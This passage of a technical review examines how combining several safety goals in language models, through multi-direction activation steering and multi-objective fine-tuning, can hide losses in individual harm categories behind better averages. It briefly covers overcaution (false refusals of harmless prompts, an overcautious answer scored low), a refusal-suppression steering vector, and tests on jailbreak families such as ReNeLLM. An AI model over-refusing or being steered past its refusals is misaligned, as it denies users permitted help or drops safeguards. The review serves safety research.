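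The linear approximation also assumes that the directions' effects on r · v add up without interacting. Real models are not linear, and neither is a safety score, because each answer either passes or fails. If two directions each use up 0.6 of a safety margin of 1, neither does visible harm alone, but together they turn a safe answer into an unsafe one, which the cosine between them would not predict.

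Experiments on whether right angles are enough have given mixed results. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report that van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found destructive interference when they summed several vectors into one, while Stolfo and colleagues (2025) successfully combined two instructions by adding their vectors at separate layers. Kang and colleagues tested vectors for output language, conciseness and the suppression of refusal on four models, adding each at a layer that suited it. The language and refusal vectors were nearly at right angles, and on average the pair worked better than a prompt asking for both changes. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in the later layers, and that pair generally did worse than the prompt.

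Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors may need to be at right angles to be combined. Their evidence is weak. The overlap was positive, which strengthens both pushes in the calculation above, and it appeared in later layers than those where they added the vectors. The two prompts also set different standards, because a model will readily follow an instruction to be brief, but its safety training works against an instruction not to refuse.

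### Several vectors for one goal

Averaging is most likely to work when all the vectors serve related goals. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built a Steering Vector Ensemble for social bias. For each of nine kinds of bias, such as age, race and religion, they computed vectors from 50 sets of contrasting prompts and kept the one that worked best. The ensemble is the unweighted mean of those nine vectors. They tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that a model can answer wrongly by relying on a stereotype.

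The ensemble scored higher than the unsteered model on all nine kinds of bias in all three models tested, so its better overall score didn't hide a loss in any of these 27 comparisons. In 19 of them, it also beat the vector tuned for that particular bias. In the other eight, the tuned vector scored higher, by up to 3.5 points for gender bias on Llama-3.1-8B, so using the ensemble meant giving up some of the available improvement.

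The average of nine perpendicular vectors would be short, but Siddique and colleagues also varied the multiplier applied to it, so the steering was not necessarily weak. They found that the vectors for related biases, such as gender and sexuality, were most similar in the middle layers, where they applied the steering. They suggest that averaging preserves a shared representation of bias and reduces the effect of quirks in each dataset. Computing a single vector from all the contrasting prompts worked much less well. On Mistral-7B, that vector lowered accuracy on the full bias test from 53.6% to 40.5%, while the averaged vector raised it to 69.3%.

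The ensemble lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge rather than bias, from 50.3% to 46.6%. The other two models did not lose accuracy on the test.

Another of the study's tests comes close to showing compensation within a category. Siddique and colleagues applied the nine vectors to questions that combine race with socioeconomic status, which they had not used for tuning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.2% without steering and 90.2% with the ensemble. Used alone, four of the nine vectors lowered the score by 0.9 to 2.1 points, and the other five raised it by 0.8 to 1.5. The harm from those four vectors when used alone is not visible in the ensemble's one-point gain. The differences are small, though, and each vector was tested alone at its own strength but has only one ninth of the weight in the ensemble. Siddique and colleagues did not test the ensemble with individual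 vectors left out, and they list the choice of subsets as future work. It is therefore an inference that four vectors do harm inside the ensemble and that the others make up for it.

### Separate directions for separate harms

When the goals differ, the developer also has to decide which directions a given prompt needs. SafeSteer has a separate direction for each category of harm. MAT-Steer learns a gate for each direction, which sets when and how strongly that direction is applied. Its training also encourages the directions to be at right angles to each other.

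K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, does without a stored vector for each goal. They train a small neural network to classify activations, then compute a loss L that falls as the network's scores for the wanted classes rise and its scores for the unwanted ones fall. The steering step follows the gradient of that loss:

a′ = a − α∇L.

Because the classifier is not linear, the gradient depends on the current activation, so the same goals can push it differently on different prompts. Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on conversational tones and debating styles, not on harms. Its average effect was usually smaller with three targets than with one. On OLMo-2-7B, for example, the gain in the probability of the target tones fell from 0.37 to 0.09. Part of that decline comes from the measure, since the classifier's probabilities add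 up to one and the average over three targets cannot exceed a third. The researchers averaged the results over all combinations of targets, so a combination that strengthened one tone and weakened another would not stand out.

In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present CAM-Steer, which keeps a direction for each category but sets the mixture of directions separately for each prompt. They first average the activations at the last token of each prompt, which gives a mean μ⁺ for safe prompts and a mean μ⁻ₖ for unsafe prompts in category k. The direction dₖ is μ⁺ − μ⁻ₖ, scaled to length one. The two means, also scaled to length one, serve as reference points s (safe) and uₖ (unsafe).

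When a prompt arrives, the method estimates its risk in each category. Writing z for the current activation h scaled to length one, the margin

mₖ = z · uₖ − z · s

is larger the closer the activation lies to the unsafe reference point. A second scale turns the margin into a weight wₖ between 0 and 1. The weight is 0 up to the level that 95% of safe prompts stay below, then rises in a straight line to 1 at the median for unsafe prompts in that category.

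The next step combines the directions. The method removes from each dₖ the part that lies along z and rescales the rest to length one, giving gₖ. It then adds these up according to risk,

q = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇,

and rescales q to a unit vector d. Finally it turns the activation towards d by an angle θ:

h′ = |h| (cos θ · z + sin θ · d).

The length of the activation stays the same because z and d are at right angles. Each category has a maximum angle φₖ, and θ is the weighted average of these maxima, multiplied by the largest weight. If all the weights are zero, the activation does not change.

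Suppose a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B gets a weight of 0.8 for privacy, 0.4 for financial harm and 0 for everything else. For that model, Wang and colleagues chose maximum angles of 22.5° for privacy and 37.5° for financial harm. The weighted average is 27.5°, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a turn of 22°.

Rescaling q prevents the shrinkage caused by plain averaging, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between directions. In this example, the privacy weight is 0.8 and the financial weight is 0.4. If the two directions had a cosine of −0.5, the push along the financial direction would be 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, the same cancellation as before. The method would then fail to steer against the financial risk even though it had estimated that risk correctly.

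### Seven categories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B

Wang and colleagues compared CAM-Steer with nine other methods, scoring each category separately on 200 prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests. The table gives defence success rates in per cent and lists the categories from the unsteered model's weakest to its strongest. An arrow marks a score below the unsteered model's.

| Method | Drugs | Violence | Financial | Hate | Privacy | Self-harm | Sexual | Mean |
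|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.5 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 72.43 |
| CAA | 85.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 79.0 | 94.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 87.14 |
| SafeSteer | 71.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 75.5 ↓ | 81.79 |
| CAST | 62.0 | 56.5 ↓ | 63.0 | 70.0 ↓ | 74.0 ↓ | 82.5 ↓ | 76.0 ↓ | 69.14 ↓ |
| AdaSteer | 75.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 ↓ | 90.0 | 79.36 |
| AlphaSteer | 69.0 | 63.5 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 77.14 |
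| MAT-Steer | 60.0 ↓ | 60.5 | 64.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 83.5 ↓ | 90.0 | 72.79 |
| K-Steering | 72.5 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 76.5 ↓ | 70.0 ↓ | 85.0 ↓ | 77.71 |
| ORBIT-R | 65.5 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 92.0 | 77.21 |
| ORBIT-B | 68.5 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 ↓ | 91.0 | 78.79 |
| CAM-Steer | 93.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 92.71 |

CAA adds a single direction. CAST (the conditional method Siu and colleagues also used), AdaSteer and AlphaSteer are variants of steering towards refusal. The two ORBIT methods rotate the activation towards a combined target for several attributes.

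Nine of the ten methods raised the mean score, but five of those nine lowered the score in at least one category. K-Steering had the largest loss. Its mean rose from 72.43% to 77.71%, while its self-harm score fell from 86.5% to 70.0%, so it mishandled 60 of 200 self-harm prompts instead of 27. Its gains in four categories total 57.5 points and its losses in the other three total 20.5, so the mean across all seven rose by 5.3 points. SafeSteer raised the mean to 81.79%, but its sexual content score fell from 88.5% to 75.5%, and the number of mishandled prompts in that category rose from 23 to 49.

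Both large losses are in categories where the unsteered model was strongest, as in the invented example earlier. Checking only the lowest category score would have missed them, because that score rose from 60.5 to 70.0 under K-Steering and to 71.5 under SafeSteer.

In these results, gains in other categories mask a loss on sexual content. Wang and colleagues ran each method only as a whole, so the table can't show which direction caused a loss. For SafeSteer, interference between directions may not be the explanation. They gave it the true harm category of every prompt, which presumably determined which direction was applied. If so, the loss on sexual content came from the direction meant to improve safety in that category. CAST, which uses a refusal direction, lost almost as much on sexual content (12.5 points), so a loss of this size can occur without combining category directions.

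K-Steering's loss on self-harm may also partly reflect incoherent output. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled it safe, and they treated malformed text as a failure. In all four examples they print, including one about suicide, K-Steering made the model produce a broken web address instead of an answer. A broken link and dangerous advice both fail a person in crisis, but in different ways, and the defence success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

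The way they tuned the methods could also have allowed such losses. For every method, they chose the settings with the highest mean defence success on a separate set of prompts and used the result in the worst category only to break ties. A setting that gained 57.5 points in some categories and lost 20.5 in others would be chosen over one that gained 30 points and lost nothing.

Four methods, CAA, AlphaSteer, ORBIT-R and CAM-Steer, avoided such losses and improved all seven categories on this model. However, CAA also increased false refusals. On 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share the model answered fell from 94.5% to 85.0% with CAA, compared with 96.0% with CAM-Steer.

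The pattern of losses also changed with the model. On Qwen3-8B, K-Steering slightly improved the self-harm score but lowered the privacy score from 82.5% to 70.0%, and its mean also fell. SafeSteer lost only half a point on sexual content on Qwen3-8B and gained half a point on Gemma-2-9B. CAA raised Qwen3-8B's mean by 0.57 points, but three categories fell by up to 1.5 points. CAM-Steer improved the score in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and category. In the exception, self-harm on Gemma-2-9B, the score fell by one prompt in 200.

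Breaking results down differently can reveal losses in a method that looked uniformly good. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on seven families of jailbreaks, with 100 prompts in each, using directions built for attack families instead of harms. CAA raised the overall rate by only 0.14 points, from 76.14% to 76.29%, but it gained 9 points on multilingual attacks and lost 9 on ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside nested prompts. CAM-Steer raised the overall rate to 82.00%, gaining 12 and 14 points on those two families but losing one point on each of two others.

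### Prompts that involve several harms

A real request can involve more than one harm, such as stealing someone's personal data to commit fraud. To test such prompts, Wang and colleagues selected BeaverTails examples labelled with two to five of the seven categories. There are 200 prompts each for two, three and four harms, but only 28 for five, so each prompt in that group changes the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. The next table gives defence success rates for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

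| Method | Two harms | Three | Four | Five (28 prompts) | All 628 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| CAA | 87.5 | 83.5 | 87.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| SafeSteer | 73.5 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 85.7 | 72.5 |
| AdaSteer | 73.0 | 72.5 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| MAT-Steer | 71.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 67.9 | 75.2 |
| K-Steering | 87.0 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| CAM-Steer | 85.0 | 85.5 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 87.7 |

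SafeSteer and AdaSteer raised the mean in the first test by 9.4 and 6.9 points, but both made the model less safe on these prompts. K-Steering did well on these prompts despite its loss on self-harm, so neither test could replace the other.

CAM-Steer was the only method to raise the overall rate on all three models, but its lead over CAA on Llama is small. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the directions from three samples of training prompts, the overall rate ranged from 86.0% to 87.7%, and the lowest run matched CAA's score. On prompts with five harms, the 28.6-point gain reflects an increase from 18 safe answers to 26.

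An answer passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the prompt's categories. That is a sensible standard for safety, but a single pass or fail for the whole prompt can't show which harm a steering method left unaddressed. In one printed example, a request combined self-harm with violence. The unsteered model offered only sources of support, while the model steered with CAA or AdaSteer offered support and then discussed information relevant to the method of harm. Wang and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't indicate how common it is.

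### Taking the combination apart

Wang and colleagues tested CAM-Steer with parts of the procedure changed. The table shows how much the mean over the seven categories changed, in percentage points.

| Change to CAM-Steer | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector and one direction for all harms | −5.79 | −4.78 | −1.29 |
| Equal weights for all seven directions | −1.86 | −2.64 | −1.31 |
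| Only the direction with the highest risk | −0.65 | −2.14 | −0.21 |
| Addition instead of rotation | −6.36 | −9.16 | −1.64 |
| Addition that moves the activation equally far | −1.57 | −2.36 | −0.36 |

Having separate directions to choose from matters more here than combining them. Using only the most relevant direction lowers the score by 0.2 to 2.1 points, while replacing all seven with one general direction lowers it by up to 5.8. Adding a vector instead of rotating the activation causes a large drop, but the drop shrinks when the vector moves the activation as far as the rotation did, so most of it came from moving the activation less.

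These are averages, so any of the changes could have helped one category and hurt another. None of them removes one category's direction while keeping the other six. Even for the method with the most detailed results, it is unknown whether the privacy direction, for example, makes the model worse on self-harm, and whether another direction offsets that effect.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, found a similar benefit from selecting directions in image generators. Weighting their category directions by each prompt's true labels reduced unsafe images more than weighting them equally, and the images matched their prompts about as well. For this comparison, they reported only the overall rate of unsafe images.

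The largest set of safety directions comes from Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and computed a direction vₖ for each of 20 safety principles, including privacy, child safety and medical misinformation. Their method adds a direction only if the activation lies closer to the average for unsafe examples of that principle than to the average for safe ones, by more than a margin δ:

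h′ = h + α × (the sum of vₖ over all principles where |h − μₖ safe| − |h − μₖ unsafe| > δ).

In an ablation on two models, Li and colleagues removed this condition and applied all 20 directions to every prompt. With the condition, steering cut the share of unsafe outputs by 45 percentage points on the smaller model and 40 on the larger. Without it, the reductions were 5 and 25 points. They conclude that selecting directions is necessary and warn that applying all of them can cause interference.

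Applying all 20 directions may also have worked poorly because the combined push was too strong. The sum of 20 unit vectors at right angles has length √20, about 4.5, and the sum is longer if the vectors tend to point the same way. Applying all 20 at the same α therefore probably pushed the activation much further than the selective version did. Li and colleagues also found that raising α from 2.0 to 2.5 was enough to lose part of the benefit. Testing all 20 directions, rescaled to the same total length as the selected ones, would help show whether the poor result came from too strong a push, conflicting directions, or both.

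Their main results don't show losses on individual principles either. They count an output as unsafe if it scores 4 or higher on a five-point scale for any of the 20 principles, and report the counts separately for the reasoning and the final answer. On 2,000 held-out prompts, steering reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's unsafe final answers from 360 to 203. Violations of one of the rarer principles could still have risen while the total fell.

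## What can fine-tuning for several goals at once give up?

Fine-tuning combines safety goals in the training objective, whereas steering combines them later, while the model runs. If fine-tuning makes the model worse in some way, that change stays in its parameters.

### Training on a weighted sum

Many developers fine-tune with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. When there are several goals, each has its own reward, and the developer combines them in a weighted sum, as with the losses described earlier. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) uses nonnegative weights that sum to one.

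Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6, and self-harm safety and honesty have 0.2 each. Training raises average helpfulness by 0.10, lowers self-harm safety by 0.08 and leaves honesty unchanged. The combined reward changes by

0.6 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.060 − 0.016 = +0.044.

The model has improved on the combined reward, the only measure that training uses. The self-harm score would have to fall by 0.30 to cancel the gain in helpfulness. The arithmetic is the same as for a benchmark total, but the combined reward determines which model the developer gets instead of only measuring a finished one.

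The loss can also grow as training continues. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse a prompt with two typical answers, one of them better on the goal in question. In an invented example, a cautious answer scores 0.9 for self-harm safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, while a detailed answer scores 0.5 and 0.7. With the weights above and equal honesty, the detailed answer's combined reward is 0.04 higher. In Lu and Jiang's formula, each training step of size η then adds 0.04η to the detailed answer's log-odds. If the model starts by giving that answer 10% of the time, 55 steps of size 1 raise that to 50%, and average safety falls from 0.86 to 0.70. Further training moves safety towards 0.50. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which would stop the drift partway.

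The general result covers any number of answers. If s is the combined reward, a small step changes goal m by approximately

η × Cov(rₘ, s),

where rₘ is the reward for goal m, and the covariance runs over the answers the model currently gives, averaged over prompts. A goal improves if answers with a higher combined reward also tend to do better on that goal, and it gets worse if they tend to do worse. For a weighted sum, the covariance is w₁Cov(rₘ, r₁) + w₂Cov(rₘ, r₂) + …, so it can be worked out for the example. If all three rewards vary equally and honesty is unrelated to self-harm safety, the sign for self-harm safety is that of 0.2 + 0.6ρ, where ρ is its correlation with helpfulness. Any correlation below −1/3 makes it fall.

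Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining goals by training models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but lost accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain weighted sum had this problem. Raising the weight of any goal whose covariance dropped too low helped on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9 and ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%. These were not safety goals, but the formula doesn't depend on what the rewards measure.

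### Why the weights may not set the priorities

Adding a reward changes how much the existing rewards count. Suppose the developer of the model above adds user ratings with a weight of 0.25, then divides all the weights by 1.25 so that they sum to one again. The weight on helpfulness drops to 0.48, the weights on self-harm safety and honesty drop to 0.16 each, and user ratings get 0.20. Scoring 0.10 worse on self-harm safety and 0.10 better on user ratings would have lowered an answer's total reward by 0.02 before the change, but now raises it by 0.004. In OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, a new reward signal weakened an older one.

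Dividing by 1.25 shrinks every reward equally, so it does not by itself change which answer scores highest. But it weakens the older rewards relative to anything outside the sum, such as a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model.

Some training methods also discard information when they add rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares several answers to the same prompt. It totals each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, which could be safety and helpfulness. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, their training signals are −0.71 and +0.71. The signals are the same if the second passes both, so training encourages passing both tests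 no more strongly than passing one.

If two answers pass only on helpfulness and a third passes only on safety, every total is 1, so all three answers get a signal of zero. Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately before adding them. In the two-answer case, passing both goals then gives twice the signal of passing one. In the three-answer case, an equally weighted sum is still zero because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites.

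Liu and colleagues also found that when one goal is much easier than another, the model often improves on the easier goal regardless of how the two are weighted. They recommend giving the reward for the easier goal only when the answer reaches a threshold on the harder one. For example, a developer could count helpfulness only in safe answers. Their own experiments covered tool use, maths and coding.

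Correlated rewards also distort the sum, because adding them counts what they share once per reward. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove the correlation before adding, but their correction can give the lighter-weighted reward a negative weight. In a maths experiment with two nearly identical rewards, training with this correction lowered the lighter-weighted reward.

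The training data also sets weights, because a loss averaged over examples weights each category by its share of the examples, just as a benchmark total weights each category by its share of the prompts. A single preference label can also mix up two goals. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models to be safer with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They had to clean their data first, because 87.2% of the rejected answers in one public dataset, HH-RLHF, were safe and had been rejected for being less helpful rather than less safe.

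### Objectives that protect individual goals

A Pareto improvement raises at least one goal and lowers none. A model is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement on it is available. Maximising a weighted sum of the goals with positive weights always gives a Pareto optimal model, since any Pareto improvement would raise the sum further. But that model can still be worse on self-harm than it was before training. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness by training at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. By definition, no point on such a frontier is a Pareto improvement on any other.

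Constraints set limits on individual goals. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one primary goal while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) weights some goals and constrains the rest. If each category's threshold is its score before training, meeting every threshold guarantees that, on the data used for checking, no category's average score falls.

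Safe RLHF, an influential earlier method, has only one such limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it as

maximise E[r] − β × KL, subject to E[c] ≤ C,

where r is the helpfulness reward, c is a cost for harm, E is the average over prompts and answers, and KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference model. Because c covers every kind of harm, less violence can make room for more self-harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and adds a probabilistic one.

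A worst-goal objective optimises whichever goal is doing worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this to groups of problems sorted by difficulty:

minimise over models the maximum, over weights q, of q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ.

A min-max objective puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so its solution has the lowest possible worst-group loss. The objective doesn't prevent the loss of a group that starts out strong from rising until that group becomes the worst.

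*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual answers. On harmless prompts, its reward uses the minimum of several scores to stop safety alone from dominating. An overcautious answer that scores 1.0 for safety, 1.0 for honesty and 0.1 for usefulness has a mean of 0.7 but a minimum of 0.1.

The next table applies each rule to the invented bundle from earlier, in which violence gained 20 points, fraud 12 and privacy 4, while self-harm fell from 90 to 76.

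| Rule | What it guarantees when met | Does the bundle pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher weighted sum | The weighted average rises | Yes, by 5.5 points |
| Higher worst score | The lowest category score rises | Yes, from 65 to 76 |
| Pareto improvement | No category falls | No |
| At most a 5-point fall in any category | No category falls by more than 5 points | No |

A developer could make the worst-goal rule stricter by maximising the smallest gain in any category instead of the lowest score. Leaving the model unchanged gives every category a gain of zero, so a true optimum would have no category below its starting score. But training may not reach that optimum. Lu and Jiang's nine methods included one based on constraints and one close to a worst-goal objective, and both lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

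### Limiting how many prompts get worse

All these rules, applied to categories, still work with averages. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, set a limit on the share of individual prompts that get worse. They start with a set of prompts x, each paired with a safe response y, and define the degradation on each pair as

Δ = log π₀(y | x) − log π(y | x),

where π₀ is the probability under a reference model and π the probability after fine-tuning. A degradation of 0.1 means the safe response has become about 10% less likely. At 1.5 it has become 78% less likely.

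They prove that a limit on the average doesn't rule out severe failures. Suppose the mean degradation must be at most μ, degradation above a larger threshold τ is unacceptable, and α is a share of prompts small enough that ατ < μ. If that share degrades by τ + η and the other prompts don't change, the mean is α(τ + η). For a small enough positive η, the mean stays within μ even though a share α of prompts exceeds the threshold. For instance, if 5% of prompts degrade by 1.5 and the others don't change, the mean is 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, so a developer who required a mean of at most 0.08 would accept the model.

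The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not that training tends to produce it. It also assumes that no prompt improves, in which case a mean of 0.08 allows at most 8% of prompts to degrade by 1 or more. This limit no longer holds if some prompts improve. If the other 95% of prompts improved by 0.1, the mean would be 0.075 − 0.095 = −0.02, which looks like a gain in safety.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore require that at most a share α of prompts degrade by more than τ. This is a chance constraint. A count of prompts jumps as each one crosses the threshold, which gives training no slope to follow, so they replace it with a ramp:

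g = the mean of max(0, 1 + β(Δ − τ)) − α, which must not exceed 0.

The ramp is at least 1 for every prompt past the threshold, so meeting this condition also meets the original one.

Each training step begins with v, the change to the parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on the new task. If v would push g up too fast, the method uses the nearest direction that doesn't:

d = v − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (∇g · v + κg) / |∇g|²).

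Here ∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest, and κ controls how strongly the method reacts. When g is at its limit, the correction is the projection formula from the steering methods, which removes the part of v that would increase g. When the model is over the limit, the correction also pushes it back.

The experiments set τ to 0.1, β to 10 and α to 0.05. With those values, the ramp simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), and the constraint limits average degradation to 0.005. The tested version is therefore also a limit on an average, though a very strict one in which improvements count as zero and can't offset losses. None of the seven other defences in the comparison was a plain limit on the mean, so the results don't show that counting prompts made the difference.

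They trained three models in two stages. They first trained each model on 5,000 prompts with safe responses from BeaverTails, which produced the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on a task using 1,000 examples, half of them replaced with harmful ones, while the constraint used the same 5,000 safe pairs. A classifier judged the answers to 700 other harmful prompts. The table shows results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the percentage of harmful answers before the slash and maths accuracy after it.

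| Model | Original | After safety training | Plain fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 / 28.0 | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 / 38.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 / 18.5 | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The constraint kept harmful answers within about one point of the reference model, while plain fine-tuning added 11 to 29 points. On two of the models, it also prevented a large part of the possible gain in maths. On two easier tasks, classifying reviews and news stories, accuracy stayed above 90% and harm again stayed close to the reference.

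But the reference was poor. On Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the initial safety training had made the model less safe than the original, and the constraint preserved that loss of safety. On Qwen-3.5-4B, the same training lowered the rate of harmful answers from 43.0% to 35.0%, but the classifier's harm probability at the 90th percentile rose from 0.71 to 0.74, so the worst tenth of the answers looked slightly worse.

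The likelihood of a stored safe response is also an imperfect measure of safe behaviour. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer Qwen-3.5-4B reference model, built with a different defence, harmful answers on the review task rose from 20.4% to 37.8% despite the constraint. They conclude that their measure missed part of the reference model's extra safety, and note that they hadn't retuned the settings for it.

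### Where the allowed failures fall

A 5% allowance over 5,000 prompts permits 250 failures, and the constraint doesn't require them to be spread across categories. If self-harm had 250 prompts, every one could degrade past the threshold while the other 4,750 stayed the same. The ramp permits fewer severe failures. A prompt that degrades by 1.5 counts as 15 failures, so the allowance covers only 16 such prompts, though these could still be most of a very small category.

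A separate constraint for each category would close this gap. With a limit of five per cent, the model could fail on at most 12 of 250 self-harm prompts, however well it did in other categories. Entesari and Fazlyab did not test this. They scored each answer by its highest harm probability in any category and reported only the overall rates, so their results can't show whether the failures were concentrated in particular categories.

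*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) sets a stricter condition that covers the whole distribution of harm. For every level of harm, the trained model must be no more likely to exceed it than the reference model. Severe failures therefore can't become more likely overall, but they can still shift from fraud to self-harm, because the condition compares the two distributions without matching prompts or categories.

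### Do some training objectives lose less?

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives on the same harmless data. The objectives included supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the given answers, DPO, a version with a penalty for moving away from the original model, inoculation prompting and ORPO. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. ORPO combines imitation with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones.

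Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the training objectives left Llama-3.1-8B about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks after a little training, but that differences emerged as training continued, with vulnerability rising fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 fragments of maths text, the model trained with ORPO had a slightly lower attack success rate than the one trained with inoculation prompting (8.7% versus 9.3%), but much lower maths accuracy (60.0% versus 73.5%).

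The averages over all training lengths give weaker support. On maths, ORPO did best at 6.8%, but the penalised version did worst at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, all six objectives were within 1.6 points of each other and their confidence intervals overlapped. Averaging short and long runs could hide differences that appear late in training, so the choice of objective may still matter for long runs.

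The methods also ranked differently depending on the side effect measured. At the two longest training lengths, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting all made the model agree more with statements expressing narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic traits. ORPO and the penalised version caused no significant change. A developer who tested only for jailbreaks would therefore miss this side effect of inoculation prompting, and testing only for these traits would miss the penalised version's weakness on maths.

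### Safety gains that lasted

Later training doesn't always erase earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) covers models that carry out tasks with simulated software tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's medication without giving the amount. Qwen-2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it before safety training, but asked for the amount afterward.

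Plaut trained four models with DPO on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other, and on both at once. Persistence is the share of the safety gap between safety-only and helpfulness-only training that remained after training on safety and then helpfulness:

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

The average was 84%, with a range of 64% to 105% across models and settings. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived on average. In the run by Meng and colleagues described earlier, the second step undid about 23% of the first step's safety gain. The 84% and 23% figures have different baselines, but most of the gain remained in both cases.

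Despite this persistence, safety and helpfulness still traded off across all the training configurations. Gains in one went with losses in the other, and a straight line relating the two changes explained 77% of the variation. The result of training on both goals at once fell on the same line, even though the data included examples that did well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options. This may be partly because there were fewer usable examples for the joint goal. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak, and tested only DPO on one benchmark. The safety score was an average over 72 tasks, so the missing 16% could be spread evenly or come from a few kinds of risk.

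### When the benchmark decides the answer

Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model less safe can depend on the test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless data and pooled 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, which supplied 440 of the prompts, but more on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The result for the pooled set therefore depends on how many prompts each source contributes.

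Some apparent safety losses came from errors by the judge model. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions often replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Qwen3-4B's measured harm rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such scores to the judge mistaking a loss of coherence for a loss of safety, and recommend measuring coherence alongside safety.

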